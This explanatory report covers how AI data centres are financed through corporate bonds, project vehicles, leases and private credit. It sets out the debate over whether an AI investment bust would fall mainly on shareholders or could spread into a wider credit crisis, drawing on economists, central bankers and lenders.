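# AI Infrastructure Debt and Financial Stability: How Platform Companies and AI Labs Differ as Borrowers

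## How AI data centres are paid for

AI infrastructure debt is money that companies borrow to build data centres for artificial intelligence and fill them with chips. A data centre is a large building full of computers, with its own power supply and cooling. AI developers need very large ones to train their models and run them for customers. Until recently, the richest technology firms paid for most of this construction with cash from their existing businesses. Their planned spending now exceeds that cash, and younger companies with weaker finances are also building, largely on credit. Economists, investors and central banks disagree about whether the resulting debt could damage the whole financial system or would hurt only the companies' shareholders and lenders.

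Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that, if all the American data centres already in the pipeline are built, they will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, an average of roughly 3.6% of US economic output a year. Even a much smaller programme would need a great deal of outside money.

### Who builds and who pays

Four kinds of company matter most. Platform companies are the large, profitable technology firms that own the biggest cloud and data-centre networks, chiefly Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Many sources call them hyperscalers, though their lists differ and several add Oracle. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom design the processors that run AI models. Specialist cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, are younger firms that buy AI chips, largely on credit, and rent them out. The press often calls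 them neoclouds. AI labs, the best known being OpenAI and Anthropic, develop and sell AI models, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. Property developers, which put up the buildings, and banks and funds, which lend, are also involved.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus, which draws about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households, costs $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Most of the equipment spending is on about 1,170 racks of Nvidia processors. The building estimate is $11 million per megawatt, in the middle of the $8 million to $14 million range that *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives for the shell of an AI data centre.

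A developer typically buys the land, arranges the grid connection and looks for a tenant, because few lenders will finance an empty building of this size. Once it has a signed lease, it borrows most of the construction cost and pays the contractors and the utility. The tenant usually buys the chips. If the tenant is a specialist cloud company, it takes out a second set of loans to buy them and pays the server makers, who pay Nvidia. Once the campus opens, the cloud company sells computing time to an AI lab, which pays with money from its users and, since this does not yet cover its costs, from its investors. The cloud company uses the lab's payments to cover rent, electricity and the chip loans, and the developer uses the rent to pay interest on the building loan. Both groups of lenders therefore depend indirectly on what people will pay for AI.

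When the tenant is a platform company, it can pay the rent from advertising, software or retail income even if its AI customers leave. Lenders know this, and Van Nieuwerburgh argues that AI labs in effect gain access to data centres through the balance sheets and credit standing of the platform companies.

In one real case, Anthropic has separate financing for Google's AI processors (called TPUs) and for the buildings that house them, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Roughly $35 billion of debt pays for the processors, and Broadcom has agreed to support much of that financing, on certain conditions, if Anthropic stops paying. Five companies have issued about $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres that Anthropic leases from Fluidstack, a specialist cloud company. Google provides conditional support if Fluidstack stops paying rent. The chips account for about 70% of the borrowing,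 close to the two-thirds share of equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. In both parts of the arrangement, a stronger company conditionally backs a weaker one's payments.

### Equity, debt and the ways to borrow

Companies raise outside money in two basic forms, equity and debt. Equity is money from owners, who receive a share of whatever profit is left and have no right to get their money back. Debt is money from lenders, which the company must repay with interest on fixed dates, whatever its profits.

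Suppose the owner of the building and power connection above, which cost $2.6 billion together, puts in $0.6 billion of equity and borrows $2.0 billion at 7%. Interest comes to $140 million a year. If the rent leaves $240 million after running costs, the owner keeps $100 million before repaying any of the loan, a return of about 17%. If the rent leaves only $140 million, the owner earns nothing but the lenders still receive all their interest. Below that level the owner defaults, and the lenders can sell the building. If it fetches $1.9 billion, the owner's equity takes the first loss, all $0.6 billion of it, and the lenders lose $0.1 billion. Higher leverage, meaning that debt covers more of the cost, raises the owner's return in good years but also means that a smaller fall in value is enough to cause the lenders a loss.

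Large companies with good credit mostly borrow by selling corporate bonds, which are tradeable promises to pay interest and then repay the loan. Pension funds, insurers and investment funds buy most of these bonds. The whole company is responsible for repayment, so a buyer of Microsoft's bonds does not depend on the success of any particular data centre.

Bank loans fund much of the construction of data centres. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, calls project-level construction debt the foundation of data-centre financing. The bank lends against a single campus and releases money as the work proceeds. Borrowers can also use private credit, in which investment funds negotiate a loan directly with the borrower and usually hold it until it falls due. Private credit typically costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan, according to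 *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, a guide by the law firm White & Case. On a $2 billion loan, that adds $30 million to $40 million a year. Borrowers accept the higher cost because private lenders move faster, tailor the loan's conditions to the project and renegotiate more readily when a project runs late.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, up from almost nothing. These made up nearly 8% of all private credit lending. The average loan was $169 million, against $90 million in other sectors, with a term of a little under five years and interest about 6 percentage points above the benchmark rate, much the same as for other borrowers. The $200 billion is only a rough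 guide to data-centre lending, because it covers any firm that the data provider PitchBook labels as artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, and many of those firms write software and own no buildings.

A company can lease a data centre instead of buying it. The tenant gets the use of the building at once and promises fixed payments, often for ten years or more, so the lease is economically close to a loan even where the accounts do not yet show it as one. The landlord can borrow against the tenant's promise. A project vehicle, also called a special purpose entity or SPV, is a separate company set up to do this for one data centre, which it owns. Outside investors and sometimes the future tenant put in the equity, lenders supply the rest, and the tenant's rent repays them. If the vehicle fails, its lenders can seize the building, but they have no claim on the tenant beyond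 the lease unless the tenant has given a guarantee.

Project vehicles let far more investors take part. Developers, infrastructure funds and property trusts can supply the equity, while banks, private credit funds and bond buyers supply the debt. But Van Nieuwerburgh points out that each vehicle may carry a lot of debt relative to the value of its one building, while the platform company that rents the building still reports very little debt.

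### Four measures of a borrower

Lenders and investors judge these companies by a handful of terms that recur in every argument about AI debt.

A company's free cash flow is the cash from its operations minus its capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Its free cash flow was therefore about minus $35 billion. A company with negative free cash flow must run down its savings, sell shares or borrow.

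EBITDA stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and is a rough measure of the income available to service debt. The $2.6 billion building in the example has EBITDA of $240 million and debt of $2.0 billion, a little over eight times as much. Lenders would balk at that multiple for an ordinary company, but may accept it for a building with a long lease and a strong tenant. EBITDA makes businesses whose equipment wears out quickly look stronger than they are, because it leaves out depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of an asset. For a company that owns mostly chips, depreciation is among the largest costs.

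An investment-grade credit rating signals a low risk of default. The rating agency S&P counts ratings from AAA down to BBB− as investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds hold few or no bonds rated below investment grade, so a company that loses that rating also loses a large group of lenders and pays more interest to the rest. If its interest rate rises from 5% to 7%, for example, each $1 billion of new debt costs it an extra $20 million a year.

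A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. If insuring $10 million of a company's bonds costs 1% a year, the buyer pays $100,000 annually. If the company defaults and its bonds turn out to be worth 40 cents on the dollar, the buyer receives $6 million. The price reflects how risky investors think the borrower is. In this example, a 1% price and a 60% loss on default imply a yearly chance of default of about 1.7%, or somewhat less because sellers also charge for bearing the risk.

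### From cash flow to debt

The platform companies entered the AI boom with little debt. Aldasoro and colleagues found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long owed less relative to their assets than other American non-financial firms, because their businesses earned enough to pay for new investment. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, capital expenditure by these five companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

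Forecasts of 2026 spending rose all year. In February, Angelo (2026) reported in *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors* that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend a combined $630 billion. By the end of April, Goldman (2026) put the figure at about $700 billion in *Fortune*'s AI newsletter. Van Nieuwerburgh's total also includes Oracle, which accounts for part of the last increase.

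A company short of cash could sell new shares instead of borrowing. Aldasoro and colleagues give several reasons why the platform companies have mostly not done so. AI companies' share prices swing widely, large sales are possible only for short periods, and new shares leave existing owners with a smaller part of future profits. Debt also lets a firm spread the cost of a building over the years it earns money. This argument is weaker for the chips inside, which have a much shorter useful life.

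EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026) summarises a November 2026 study of ten large technology companies by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. From late 2024 to mid-2026, the companies that build data centres invested an average of $196 billion a quarter, against operating cash flow of $198 billion. Their net borrowing, meaning new debt minus repayments, rose to $30 billion a quarter from about $3 billion in the study's baseline years before ChatGPT. The share of cash flow they paid out to shareholders fell from 27% to 14%. The investment figure is well above what these firms spent on buildings and equipment in the same quarters, so it presumably includes other outlays, such as purchases of securities or stakes in other companies.

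Chipmakers, by contrast, took in $41 billion a quarter, invested $23 billion and repaid slightly more debt than they issued. They receive some of the money that platform companies and specialist cloud companies borrow, and part of it becomes their profit.

In the same study, average debt across all ten companies fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to roughly 25% in early 2026, because their assets grew faster than their debt. This is reassuring, but the average includes the chipmakers, stops before most of the borrowing of 2026 and leaves out future lease and purchase obligations. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a second paper from the Bank for International Settlements, noted in October that a rising share of AI capital expenditure relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

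The Federal Reserve's totals for new debt are the most widely quoted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*, reports that companies issued about $130 billion of debt for advanced computing in all of 2023 and more than $680 billion in 2026 by October. These borrowers' share of the investment-grade bonds issued by companies outside finance rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. Publicly issued debt outstanding for advanced computing, including unpaid debt from earlier years, exceeds $1.1 trillion.

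Technology firms with investment-grade ratings issued most of this debt, according to *美联储重磅报告*, a summary of the Federal Reserve's report by the Chinese journalist 樊 (2026). The debt now also includes private loans, project finance and structured credit (bonds that pool many loans or rents and divide them into safer and riskier slices). The Federal Reserve's economists think strong cash flow limited the platform companies' need to borrow until 2026.

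Other estimates are lower, mainly because they count different kinds of debt. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve includes public deals and private securities that large institutions may trade among themselves under Rule 144A, but excludes securities that a company places directly with a few investors under Section 4(a)(2). The Bank of England counts only platform companies' AI-related bonds and expects them to exceed $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

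| What the estimate covers | Debt issued in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, public deals and Rule 144A securities (Federal Reserve) | more than $680 billion by October | Lichtenberg |
| AI-related debt, a market estimate | $599 billion | EconoTimes |
| AI-related investment-grade bonds | about $368 billion | EconoTimes |
| AI-related bonds of platform companies (Bank of England) | more than $305 billion, full year | Morningstar |
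| Bonds of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | $228 billion to $296 billion | EconoTimes |

The Bank of England also estimates that AI bonds make up about 8% of investment-grade issuance, far below the Federal Reserve's 31%. Most of the gap probably comes from the different totals they use. If $305 billion is 8% of issuance, the total is about $3.8 trillion, which suggests that the Bank includes bonds from banks or from many countries. If the Federal Reserve counted something near $368 billion of investment-grade AI bonds, its total would be only about $1.2 trillion. Both shares can be right, and the 31% figure is more useful for judging how much American non-financial companies' bond sales now depend on AI, while the 8% figure is more useful for judging how exposed bond investors in general are to AI.

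### When a loss becomes systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that losses in one area will impair the financial system's ability to lend, make payments and trade, and so damage the wider economy. Central banks consider managing this risk part of their job. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists the effort to "minimize and contain systemic risks" among the central bank's functions, alongside monetary policy and the supervision of individual banks.

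Whether a loss threatens financial stability depends on how it affects the institutions that bear it, which its size only partly determines. If several data-centre projects fail and the lender that loses $2.5 billion is a pension fund with no borrowing of its own, its members are poorer, but the harm may stop there. If the lender is instead a finance company with $50 billion of loans, funded by $45 billion of borrowing and $5 billion of its own capital, the same loss halves its capital to $2.5 billion. If its creditors insist on the old ratio of one dollar of capital to ten of loans, and it cannot raise new capital, it must shrink its loans from $47.5 billion to $25 billion. The $22.5 billion it has to sell or call in is nine times the original loss, and much of that will be lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Its sales push down prices, which causes losses at other lenders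 that hold similar loans. All this happens faster if the company's creditors panic and withdraw their money first.

An investment bust can also hurt the economy without causing a financial crisis. When companies stop building, contractors and suppliers lose work. Aldasoro and colleagues studied earlier investment booms in the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada and found that economic growth in the year after they ended was on average more than one percentage point lower than during the boom. Such a slowdown becomes a financial crisis only if lenders are so damaged that sound borrowers can no longer get credit.

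In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value, with Nvidia at the centre of the swings, before prices partly recovered. According to Morningstar, the Bank of England judged that hedge funds had made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing, but that the effects on other markets were limited. Most of the loss fell on shareholders, who were not owed a fixed sum and mostly had no lenders forcing them to sell. The Bank added that in a more severe shock, investors who had borrowed to buy shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans.

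## The view that shareholders would absorb the losses

Some economists and investors expect an AI bust to look like that week in November, only longer. Share prices would fall a long way and companies would build less, but lenders would still be repaid. *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (Furman, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks investors may lose a lot of money and does not claim that the data centres will pay off, but he argues that the losses are unlikely to spread through the financial system as mortgage losses did in 2008.

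Furman told Krugman (2026) in *bubbel trubbel* that nearly all his financial assets are in a global stock fund. A fall in technology shares would cost him money, but he has no obvious personal stake in whether the lenders are repaid.

### How the argument works

The argument starts with the borrowers' earnings. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) counts about $99 billion of new debt in 2026 for Amazon, about $80 billion for Alphabet, and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. At an assumed interest rate of 5%, Amazon would pay about $5 billion a year on its new debt. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $28.1 billion for the third quarter, so at that pace the new interest would take up less than 5% of its operating income.

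Brill also compares the platform companies' debt with their earnings. Since the end of 2024, their debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion, or about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of EBITDA. The leased building described earlier carried more than eight dollars of debt for each dollar of EBITDA. Brill's comparison makes the companies look somewhat stronger than they are, because EBITDA leaves out depreciation and because, as he acknowledges, they raise a lot of money through project vehicles. Brill runs North American investment-grade lending at the fund manager Invesco, whose portfolios may hold these companies' bonds. He therefore has a reason to want the bonds to keep their value, although Invesco is holding back cash to buy more if they get cheaper.

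The length of the loans also matters, because financial panics usually involve lenders who can demand their money back at short notice. A company that funds a building with overnight loans can fail as soon as lenders stop renewing them, even if the building is sound, whereas a company that has sold a ten-year bond owes only interest until the bond falls due. Furman argues that investors are mostly funding the AI build-out with long-term money like this, and that the assets do not last much longer than the debts behind them.

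Debt that pays for chips, by contrast, can outlast them. Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders gives a useful life of more than 30 years for data-centre buildings, but only five to six years for chips and servers. Once the chips reach the end of that life, holders of a ten-year bond that paid for them will depend on the company's other income. That is a reasonable risk to take with Amazon, but a much greater one with a company that owns little except chips.

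If the income from AI disappoints, the owners lose first, as in the building example, but a platform company's owners can absorb far larger losses before its lenders lose anything. Suppose a company has assets worth $2.2 trillion and owes $200 billion, so its shares are worth $2 trillion. If its AI investments turn out to be worth $500 billion less than investors believed, the shares lose a quarter of their value, but the company still has $1.7 trillion of assets to cover its $200 billion debt.

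The company can also stop building. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, and the company spent roughly $211 billion on buildings and equipment. Halving that spending would leave it with about $63 billion a year, enough to repay all its 2026 borrowing in less than two years. This assumes its existing businesses keep bringing in as much money and it can cancel building plans without large penalties.

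Shareholders have already begun to push for restraint. *Cash is king as investors draw new battle lines* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in late October investors pushed up the shares of Microsoft and Oracle for showing that they could fund their plans without constantly raising new money, and pushed down Alphabet's for burning through cash. Three weeks later, the Nasdaq 100 fell 10.4% in its worst week since March 2020 (曹, *新闻分析丨美国AI巨头债务激增背后的经济隐忧*, Xinhua, 2026).

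The bond market was much calmer. At the end of November, Brill put the spread on investment-grade bonds (the extra yield investors demand over government bonds) at a little under 0.8 percentage points. But that figure covers companies of every kind. Xinhua also reported that spreads on the platform companies' ten-year bonds had widened far more in 2026 than those of industrial companies unrelated to AI, and that the cost of insuring Amazon's, Alphabet's and Meta's debt had reached record highs. Investors are still lending to these companies, but they see more risk than before.

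### What Federal Reserve officials said

The Federal Reserve's staff economists ranked the risks in much the same order. In the minutes of the January 2026 policy meeting, they called the pressure on asset prices "elevated", mainly because shares were expensive relative to earnings, and the vulnerabilities from business debt "moderate". Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*, quotes their reasoning that most technology firms had low debts and that business debt overall had grown slowly for years, so firms could borrow more for AI. Some policymakers at the meeting were less comfortable and named increased debt financing among the AI sector's possible weak points.

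The staff made this judgement before most of the borrowing happened, though they expected more of it. Technology companies sold nearly $300 billion of bonds in 2025, according to a Moody's Analytics count that Ma cites. That is less than half of the Federal Reserve's broader count for 2026.

John Williams, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, spoke to Michael Derby of Reuters on 31 July, after several more months of borrowing. Derby asked whether the arrival of debt had created a bubble risk, and Williams replied that he did not see "a bubble kind of situation". He expects AI to transform the economy over many years. In the meantime, he said, investors have to guess how large the benefits will be, which companies will have the best models and how much those companies can charge. He thinks share prices will probably swing as the guesses change, and regards this as normal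 for a new technology.

Williams accepted that companies were now borrowing as well as raising equity, but said this differed from the leverage of the housing crisis. "Most of these businesses have very high earnings," he said, so he was "not as worried" about financial stability. He qualified this with "at least so far" and "right now", and he did not discuss specialist cloud companies or project vehicles. Williams has no commercial interest in AI loans, but he has a reason to speak carefully, since a warning from the head of the New York Fed could push prices down.

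Mary Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, made a related argument earlier in Axios' *SF Fed's Mary Daly says AI bubble not immediate risk* (2025). She cautioned against assuming that every bubble is a financial one. AI looked to her more like a "good bubble", which leaves useful things behind even if early investors never earn the returns they hoped for. By August 2026 she was more guarded. According to Reuters' *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, she said that the size and growth of the investment could look "very worrisome" taken alone, and that the rise in borrowing might become a problem. She was somewhat reassured that many announced projects did not physically exist yet, because companies that stop early leave fewer useless buildings behind.

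### The answer on negative free cash flow

Critics reply that companies with very high earnings should not be running out of cash. Amazon's free cash flow was negative over the year to September. Meta's turned negative too in October, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026).

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, answers that this is a matter of timing. He writes in the shareholder letter that Amazon pays for land, power, buildings and chips six to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them. When the company builds faster than its revenue grows, spending on new data centres exceeds income from old ones, even if every data centre is profitable. He writes that Amazon went through the same thing when it first built its cloud business and was pleased with the results.

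Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centres in its first year and $20 billion in its second, and each $10 billion brings in $3 billion a year for five years, starting the year after it is spent. The investment is good, because every $10 billion returns $15 billion. Yet in the second year the company takes in $3 billion and spends $20 billion, so its free cash flow is minus $17 billion. If each $10 billion brought in only $1.5 billion a year, the company would eventually lose a quarter of its money, but its free cash flow in the second year would be only slightly lower, at minus $18.5 billion. Jassy is right that negative free cash flow does not prove that the investment is bad, but an outsider cannot yet tell from the cash figures whether it is good.

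Jassy therefore also points to demand, writing that customers have already committed to a substantial part of the capacity that Amazon is paying for in 2026, including more than $100 billion from OpenAI. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported that sales at Amazon's cloud business rose 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly five years, and that Jassy expects about 40% in each of the next two years. Amazon's shares still fell 7% that evening. Jassy runs one of the largest borrowers and was addressing its owners, so he has good reason to present the spending as sound. The sales growth is nonetheless a fact, but the commitments are harder to value because OpenAI loses money and will need new funds from investors to honour its share.

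Brill, who lends to such companies, expects the platform companies' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, with their need to borrow starting to fall in 2028. His forecast depends on capital expenditure growing more slowly, but Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. The option to stop building protects lenders only if managers use it before the debt grows much larger, and so far Amazon's shareholders have not persuaded the company to use it.

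### What has to be true

The reassuring view holds only if the strong companies owe most of the money, their obligations outside the reported debt are manageable, and the lenders can take losses without failing.

Brill lists borrowing by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle that totals about $229 billion, a third of the Federal Reserve's count. Investment-grade companies issued most of that larger total, but an investment-grade rating does not always mean very high earnings. Furman reports that insuring against a default by Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, costs about 3% a year, roughly four times as much as a year earlier. For CoreWeave the cost is about 12%. If a default causes the same 60% loss as in the earlier example, these prices imply a yearly chance of default of up to 5% for Oracle and 20% for CoreWeave. Gary Gensler, a former chair of the US Securities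 and Exchange Commission, believes that AI is in a bubble but expects the largest technology companies to cope with a downturn, according to Xinhua. He is more worried about the smaller cloud companies that have expanded by borrowing heavily.

Hidden obligations weaken the argument in two ways. They add to what the strong companies owe, and they make it harder to cut spending quickly, since a company can drop an announced project but must keep paying for a lease it has signed. Mark Habib, who leads digital infrastructure work at the rating agency S&P, said in October that the largest platform companies may carry more AI-related debt than public information shows. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports that this makes their credit harder to assess. Furman's own figures show that the five biggest spenders have less operating cash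 left after capital expenditure, which rose from about half of that cash in 2024 to 95% over the latest four quarters. The share of capital expenditure funded by new borrowing rose from about 9% in 2024 to about a third in the year to mid-2026.

Furman's main evidence about the lenders is that they borrow little themselves. Before 2008, he writes, the firms that held risky mortgage assets had leverage of 30 to 40 times or more, so a fall of about 3% in the value of those assets could wipe out the firms' capital. The listed and unlisted funds that make many of today's private credit loans have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, so their loans would have to lose half their value before the funds' own creditors lost anything.

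He adds that lenders who know they are taking risks charge for them. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, issued at 9.6% interest, now yield about 15%. But the original buyers accepted much less for the risk than new buyers demand, and they now hold bonds worth less than they paid. Lenders became nervous after they had lent much of the money. Furman can fairly reply that a price that falls over several months does less damage than one that collapses overnight, because holders have time to adjust.

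Samuel Hanson, an economist who studies credit booms, reached a similar but less comfortable judgement about private credit in slides for a New York Fed (2026) symposium in April. He thought a systemic crisis seemed remote, but the risk of ordinary stress in credit markets was rising. He noted that if private lenders have underpriced many loans, the losses could appear in unexpected places, such as insurers and pension funds.

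## The view that an AI bust could become a credit crisis

Furman and Brill judge the risk borrower by borrower, and most of the large borrowers look sound. Those who fear a credit crisis worry that lenders to different borrowers often rely on the same payments. If those payments came into doubt, many loans would lose value together, and lenders might then refuse credit even to sound borrowers. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements warned that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026).

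### Separate deals, the same few customers

In *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, Schmedders (2026), a professor of finance at IMD Business School, argues that investors who spread their money across shares, bonds and private credit may have made the same bet several times, because many of the deals depend on a handful of technology companies.

His main example is Meta. It owns 20% of the Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own the rest. A project vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion to build it. Meta also owns 20% of a campus in El Paso, Texas, alongside BlackRock funds, and a vehicle called Sopaipilla sold about $12.5 billion of bonds to fund it. The campuses are in different states and have different majority owners, but both sets of lenders depend on Meta. When S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative,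 a warning that it may lower the rating, it did the same for both vehicles.

Meta can leave Hyperion every four years, when the lease comes up for renewal. The campus would then go up for sale, and Meta would have to make up the difference if the price fell below an agreed floor. Lenders are therefore relying on Meta's promise as well as on the building. Schmedders quotes Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the cash available for debt payments is $1.12 for every $1 due, so a fall of about 11% in that cash would leave the vehicle short.

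CoreWeave also depends on one big customer, Microsoft, which supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so the lenders need the company to find new business for those two years. A Canadian pension manager, a Fidelity mutual fund, and funds run by Blackstone and Carlyle have lent to CoreWeave or bought its bonds.

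Suppose an investor holds $100 million of a platform company's shares, $50 million of bonds from a project vehicle that rents to it, and $50 million in a private fund that lends to one of its suppliers. The platform company announces that it will halve its construction next year. It pays every bill on time, but its shares fall 25%, the bonds lose 8% because renewal of the lease looks less likely, and the private fund marks its loans down by 10%. The investor has lost $34 million, or 17%, on three holdings that looked separate. If many investors are in this position and turn down new data-centre loans, developers may be unable to refinance construction loans that fall due. Schmedders thinks a pause in AI spending could deepen in this way into a much worse slump, even if no big technology company missed a payment.

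His mechanism is plausible, but part of the loss in the example is temporary. If the platform company keeps paying, an investor who holds the bonds to maturity gets the full $50 million back. The market was also able to absorb about $14 billion of data-centre debt sold by the fund manager Pimco. Its funds had put about $28 billion into debt for one Meta and one Oracle data centre, and by late October it had sold roughly half at a profit. Bond prices fell afterwards, so the buyers took a loss that Pimco avoided.

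### Fixed repayments and speculative revenue

Brian Judge, who directs research at the Program on Finance and Democracy at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people confuse three questions: whether AI is a transformative technology, whether it is a bubble, and whether data centres will produce enough cash to repay creditors on time. Railways and telecoms networks transformed the economy, he writes, but their investors built too much too soon and creditors lost heavily. AI borrowers must make repayments that are fixed in advance, even though their revenue from AI is uncertain.

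A data centre company can default on its debt even when all its chips are rented out. Suppose a specialist cloud company borrows $1 billion at 9% to buy chips and must repay the loan in equal instalments over five years, or about $257 million a year. Renting out all the chips brings in $400 million a year, which leaves $320 million after $80 million of running costs. Then newer chips arrive and the rental price falls by a quarter. Every chip is still in use, but the company now has only $220 million a year after running costs, too little to cover the instalment. Its lenders can seize the chips, but the fall in rents has also reduced their value. Judge puts the working life of AI chips at three to five years, somewhat less than the five to six years that Amazon assumes.

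Judge expects the trouble to spread as it did in 2007, through a run on lenders outside the ordinary banking system. Doubts about some loans would cause these lenders to lose their short-term funding and force them to sell assets as prices fell.

He overstates how large the debt is likely to become when he says that AI data-centre debt will pass mortgage debt by the end of the decade if current trends persist. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that all the American data centres in the pipeline will cost $10.3 trillion by 2032, and companies will pay for a good part of that with their own cash. The argument about fixed repayments doesn't depend on the larger figure, but it does depend on revenue falling short at many borrowers at once. It also applies much more strongly to a company that rents out chips than to Microsoft, which can pay its lenders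 from other income.

### Where the argument could fail

For an AI bust to become a credit crisis, borrowers must owe more than their reported debt, the loans must go bad together, and lenders must have to sell assets or stop lending. The most detailed reply on all of these comes from Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school and describes his own stress test in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*

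The obligations are larger than the debt figures suggest. Hepp cites an S&P estimate that the five biggest cloud companies have signed about $675 billion of leases that have not yet started and therefore do not count as debt. He still considers these companies' debts manageable. Paying the $675 billion evenly over 15 years would cost them $45 billion a year, or roughly 6% of the operating cash flow that the St. Louis Fed found among the companies building data centres. They could afford this, but they would have to build less, since construction now takes nearly all their cash. The same reasoning does not apply to a specialist cloud company that has signed similar leases without similar income.

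Hepp agrees with Schmedders that investments in different asset classes can depend on the same AI demand, but argues that they would not all suffer equally. In his severe scenario, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders permanently lose only $60 billion to $140 billion. Those lending losses are 6% to 13% of the slightly more than $1 trillion in lending he counts. Shareholders and holders of the riskiest slices of debt take the first losses, mostly outside the banks.

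Hepp presents this as an illustration, and some of its inputs are uncertain. The $200 billion for private credit is his own estimate, and he could not reliably measure the guarantees that chipmakers have given. He also warns that these guarantees are weakest when lenders need them. Broadcom has promised to cover a shortfall on the chips that Anthropic leases, but its own business would suffer if AI labs stopped paying for chips. Losses could therefore exceed his range.

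The sharpest disagreement is about the lenders. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Penn Today that private lenders may rely on short-term funding that can disappear in a crisis. Viral Acharya of New York University worries about credit lines, banks' promises to lend up to an agreed amount on demand. In Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability* (2025), he predicts that private equity firms facing downgrades would draw on these lines instead of raising new equity. Banks would then have to lend more to these firms just as they weakened, and would end up bearing the risk.

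Hepp replies that many lenders to AI infrastructure do not depend heavily on short-term money. Their loans rarely trade, and they can renegotiate privately with a struggling project, so they would recognise losses slowly. Furman's estimate that private credit funds owe only about one dollar for each dollar of equity supports his argument. Together these points are a good answer to Judge's run scenario, at least for the funds. But Hepp also expects refinancing difficulties, weaker fundraising and delayed projects, which is close to the withdrawal of credit that Schmedders describes.

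Lenders have already become choosier. Feeley (2026), in the newsletter essay *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, reports that orders for the platform companies' new bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice that amount in July. Banks including JPMorgan and MUFG needed months to pass on $38 billion of construction debt for sites that Oracle leases. Debt for another Oracle site, in New Mexico, traded near 80 cents on the dollar. Feeley notes that none of these events is a default, and companies still borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars during the year.

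Even if lenders pulled back from AI, that would also not be enough to cause a general credit crisis. If technology companies sold fewer bonds, the buyers would have more money for other borrowers. Credit would tighten for everyone only if lenders had lost so much, or faced so many withdrawals, that they had nothing left to lend. The evidence so far supports the fear of a long, costly squeeze on AI borrowers better than the fear of a crisis like the one in 2008.

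### Whether the government would end up with the risk

Feeley expects the US government to take over the losses. A few tenants rent most AI data centres, he argues, and the chips inside lose most of their value in four to six years. When the first large tenant leaves, the lenders will own buildings full of ageing chips. The government has begun to treat computing power as strategic, so he argues that it will not let the data centres shut down. Data-centre debt would then resemble mortgage debt after 2008, when the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two privately owned companies that guaranteed much of the American mortgage market.

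A gap in this argument is that a data centre can be saved without saving its lenders. If a $5 billion campus fails, another company can buy it for $2 billion and keep it running, while the lenders lose much of their money. Something similar happened after the telecoms boom, when, as Hepp notes, the fibre networks became indispensable but many of the financing arrangements behind them did not survive. The government would need a reason beyond keeping the data centres running to repay the lenders.

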